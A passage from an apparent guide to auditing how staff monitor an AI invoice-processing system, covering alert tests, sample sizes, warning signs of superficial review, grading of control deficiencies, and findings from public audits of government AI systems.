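Suppose she selects 30 entries that accountants reversed after payment. Eight are from the packaging supplier and trace back to the March alert. Nineteen are isolated mistakes, which alerts about the whole process are not meant to catch. The other three are invoices that the company paid twice because the supplier sent both a PDF and a paper copy. No measure detects duplicates, so there was no alert. The auditor would not have found this fault in the monitoring's design by examining alerts.

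### Triggering an alert and reviewing threshold changes

The auditor can extend the alert test from the previous section, which uses a fictitious sample result, to cover the company's escalation rule. This rule applies if nobody responds within two working hours. With management's agreement, she asks the control owner to ignore the test message and checks whether the deputy receives the next one. Afterwards, someone has to delete the fictitious result so that it does not end up in a future baseline.

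To test threshold changes, the auditor compares the software's own change log with the threshold register and the approvals. For example, the log might show that someone raised the threshold for missing fields from 3% to 5% of invoices on June 24, while the approval is dated June 30. The measure might have triggered nine alerts in the twelve weeks before the change and one in the twelve weeks after.

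The drop in alerts could mean that the invoices improved. To find out, the auditor applies the old threshold to the later readings and gets eight alerts, so the readings had hardly changed and the higher threshold had removed seven alerts. She then looks at the checked samples and corrections from those weeks. If the seven readings had harmless causes, the new threshold may be sensible, but someone still changed it without approval. If they coincided with real errors, the change also made the monitoring worse.

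### How many alerts to test

If the list of alerts is long, the auditor tests a random sample. If she tests 25 alerts and finds no control deviations, she can say with 95% confidence only that the true deviation rate is no higher than about 11%. At a rate of 11%, a sample of 25 would contain no deviations about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The table gives the limits for other results.

| Alerts tested | Control deviations found | Highest plausible true rate |
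|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 25 | 1 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |

Whether 11% is good enough depends on what the alerts protect. The PCAOB guidance gives no sample sizes, only the principle that higher-risk controls need more testing. A sample of 60 would be reasonable for the roughly 16,000 individual invoices the system flags each year, because one missed review usually does little harm.

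These limits are too pessimistic for a short list. If the auditor tested 25 of the 40 alerts about the whole process and found no control deviations, she could be 95% confident that there were at most two among the other 15. But if three of the 40 alerts were unopened, a random sample of ten would miss all three 41% of the time. With so few alerts, it makes sense to test them all.

An external auditor gives an opinion on internal control as of the end of the year but often tests controls months earlier, so she must then bring the results up to date. In one case, PCAOB inspectors criticized auditors who had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and afterwards made only general inquiries about changes. How well the head of accounts payable investigates an alert depends on her judgment and workload, so the auditor should also examine some alerts from the last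 weeks of the year.

### When there are few or no alerts

The company might have only two alerts in a year. Even if staff handled both properly, the auditor would know little about how they would handle the next one, because two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

The auditor can get more evidence from work that staff do whether or not there is an alert. Staff draw a sample every week, which gives her 52 samples a year to examine. She can re-check some of the invoices in those samples, see what staff did about the highest counts, and confirm that the software compared every count with the threshold. She can then send a test alert to see whether someone would have responded to a real one.

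The auditor can also look at alerts from the previous year, provided the procedure and the people are the same. If they have changed, she can give the new control owner the stored documents from an old alert and watch the owner investigate it. This is weaker evidence than a real response, because the owner knows she is being watched and has set aside time for the exercise. The auditor should then report that the control appears well designed but that she has only limited evidence of how it operates.

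### Warning signs

Some patterns in the records suggest that people are only pretending to review, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close alerts within seconds | They are duplicates of an alert that someone has already investigated | Look for a link to that investigation |
| Reviewers almost always agree with the AI | Few of the flagged outputs are wrong | Re-check a random sample of accepted outputs |
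| Many alerts have identical comments | The alerts share a cause, or the software offers a fixed list of comments | Compare the comments with the documents |
| Staff wrote records after the audit request | They did the work on time but wrote it up late | Look for traces from the time, such as payment holds |
| Someone raised a threshold just before quarter-end | Volumes rise every quarter, and the company approved the change in advance | Read the approval and apply the old threshold to the new data |

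An override rate alone doesn't show how many of the errors reviewers catch, even when they agree with the system almost every time. If reviewers accept 99% of the 1,340 invoices flagged in a month, they override about 13. Those overrides could cover most of the errors if there were 15 in total, but less than 4% of them if there were 360. To find out how many errors reviewers missed, the auditor needs a second check of the invoices or a test with planted errors.

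Records written after the audit request need particular care. A late but honest record should carry the date it was written. If an employee backdated a record, the auditor has reason to doubt that person's other records, including those that look complete.

### Grading nine failed alerts

In the example, the auditor tests all 40 alerts. For 31, the records are good enough for the auditor to repeat the investigation. Six have the control owner's signature but no evidence of what the owner examined, and the auditor finds no trace of an investigation in other systems either. Nobody opened the remaining three. Nine of the 40 alerts, or 22.5%, are therefore control deviations. Under auditing standards, a control can have an occasional deviation and still be effective, but nine in 40 is too many.

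The auditor next looks for the causes. The three unopened alerts arrived during three weeks in August, when the control owner was on vacation. The software sent them to her deputy, who had left the company in June. Any other alert in those weeks would have gone unread too. The owner signed the other six within four minutes on December 30, during the annual close. The company can fix the August problem by updating the list of recipients, but fixing the December one requires giving somebody enough time to investigate.

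The US standard for audits of internal control, AS 2201, has three grades for such findings. A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.

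The nine alerts amount to at least a control deficiency. Suppose the auditor investigates them herself and finds real faults behind four, with errors totaling $3,100. She cannot judge the severity of the deficiency from that small amount alone. According to the PCAOB, severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be, whether or not one has occurred.

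She therefore considers what else could have gone wrong while nobody was reading the alerts, and whether another control, called a compensating control, would have caught it. Suppose a misstatement of $1 million would be material, and management points out that a person reviews every invoice above $10,000. The software applies this rule to the amount the AI system has read, so a $48,000 invoice misread as $4,800 would escape review.

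A better compensating control is the accountants' monthly comparison of the books with statements from every supplier that bills more than $50,000 a month. It does not depend on what the AI system read. The auditor repeats the comparison for August and December and confirms that the accountants did it on time and pursued the differences. The accountants would therefore have found a serious error in a large supplier's account within about a month. For smaller suppliers to be overstated by $1 million in one month, the company would have to book invoices that should not exist from at least 20 of them, or misread many amounts as far too high.

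A fault that affected all suppliers at once would be more dangerous. If it had doubled the error rate to 4% for three weeks, it would have produced about 280 extra wrong invoices, or $42,000 in errors at an average of $150 each. A much higher error rate would probably have taken the weekly sample past 24 errors, the level at which the software stops automatic posting, but the auditor can rely on that stop only if she has tested it.

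She would probably report a significant deficiency, because nearly a quarter of the alerts had no documented response, the list of recipients was wrong for six months, and the company's list of alerts did not show the problem. If the accountants had also skipped the supplier statements in August, she would find it much harder to rule out a material weakness. Another auditor might grade the same evidence differently, because both "reasonable possibility" and "merit attention" require judgment.

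PCAOB inspectors have seen auditors make this judgment too casually. One team accepted a compensating control as effective although the control had missed an error larger than the amount the team considered material. The guidance also warns against assessing each deficiency in isolation. The lack of a check for duplicate payments affects the same accounts as the nine alerts, so the auditor has to consider how large a misstatement the two could cause together.

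### Internal and external audit

An internal auditor can run the same tests at any time of year and for purposes other than financial reporting. If she had triggered a test alert in July, the company would have learned before the August alerts arrived that the deputy's address was out of date.

Writing about companies that develop the most advanced AI models, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors can provide deeper and more continuous assurance than most outsiders because they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. The paper also argues that findings about logging and monitoring stay current longer than findings about a model, because those controls change more slowly. This is a judgment that the paper does not measure, and in the invoice example the alert path failed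 because one employee left.

An external auditor may use internal audit's work to reduce her own. How much she can rely on it depends on the risk of the control and on how competent and objective the internal auditors are, and she must test some of their work herself. PCAOB inspectors criticized a team that relied on internal audit's tests of revenue controls without repeating any of them. At the invoice company, she could rely more on internal audit for a simple check, such as whether the software uses the approved threshold. She should judge for herself whether the control owner's investigations were adequate.

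### What public auditors have found

Government audit offices have begun to publish audits of AI systems, and several examined how the systems were monitored. The auditors mostly checked whether monitoring existed and who was responsible for it, which is more basic than checking whether staff responded to particular alerts.

The most detailed audit report is the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The auditors examined 14 models the tax office had built and put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. They looked for performance measures, evidence of ongoing monitoring, plans for dealing with faults, and records of testing and approval.

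The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14 models. The tax office had developed technical performance measures for one. It said that such measures were difficult to develop for ten others, which look for patterns in data without known answers. Only one model had defined triggers for retraining, and these were in an unapproved design document. The auditors also found cases of employees reviewing their own changes to a model's code. The lack of measures and triggers had little to do with the models' age, although all 14 had been in use for less than a year.

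The tax office did monitor some older models, which help select claims for work-related expenses for review. It reported that staff adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of closed cases for one model and 99.60% for another. The regular reports did not compare these figures with the baselines from before the tax office introduced the models in August 2021, so a reader cannot tell how much the models improved the selection. The figures also cover only the cases that staff reviewed, so they do not measure how many incorrect claims the models missed.

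Records were so poor that the auditors had to extract officials' mailboxes to collect information. The tax office could not find the advice internal audit had given it on governing AI. The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have a full model register and performance monitoring by December 2026. The Australian National Audit Office is still developing the ability to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice.

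The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) compared two systems at the state's transport department. One analyzes roadside photos to find drivers using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The department audits the system's accuracy every week and discusses performance with the vendor every quarter. In 2024, the system made 208.4 million assessments and sent 2.7 million to the vendor's reviewers, who passed on 137,000 to the state revenue office. Two people there review each potential offense, and the office issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew.

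The vendor's reviewers rejected about 95% of what the AI system flagged, which is good evidence that they did not simply approve its output. The figures do not show how many offenses the system missed in the other 205.7 million assessments. The auditors still criticized the department for not fully assessing the system's ethical risks.

The department had much weaker oversight of its other system, a chatbot for government employees called QChat. Its staff had held 72,000 conversations with QChat by June 2025. The department had a dashboard that summarized how staff used the chatbot, but did not use it to monitor them or look for new risks. The agency that runs QChat also collected data on unsafe content but had not shared it with the departments, so some misuse would have been hard to spot even with daily checks of the dashboard. The auditors recommended that the department start monitoring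 and that the agency share the data, and both agreed.

Other audits found problems with records and follow-up. In *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), the Victorian Auditor-General's Office examined whether a similar camera program was making roads safer. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the auditors could not determine this and found poor record-keeping and inaccurate data collection. Cyber Daily reports that auditors in New South Wales found the state's revenue agency had not revisited its risk assessment for an automated debt-collection system since 2023.

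*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, Canada, describes a measure that had no threshold. A ministry tracked how often government staff used Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website approved for them, but it set no target, did not report the figures to key stakeholders and did not analyze why use was low. From April to August 2025, Copilot accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI websites, and the other 94% went to unapproved sites.
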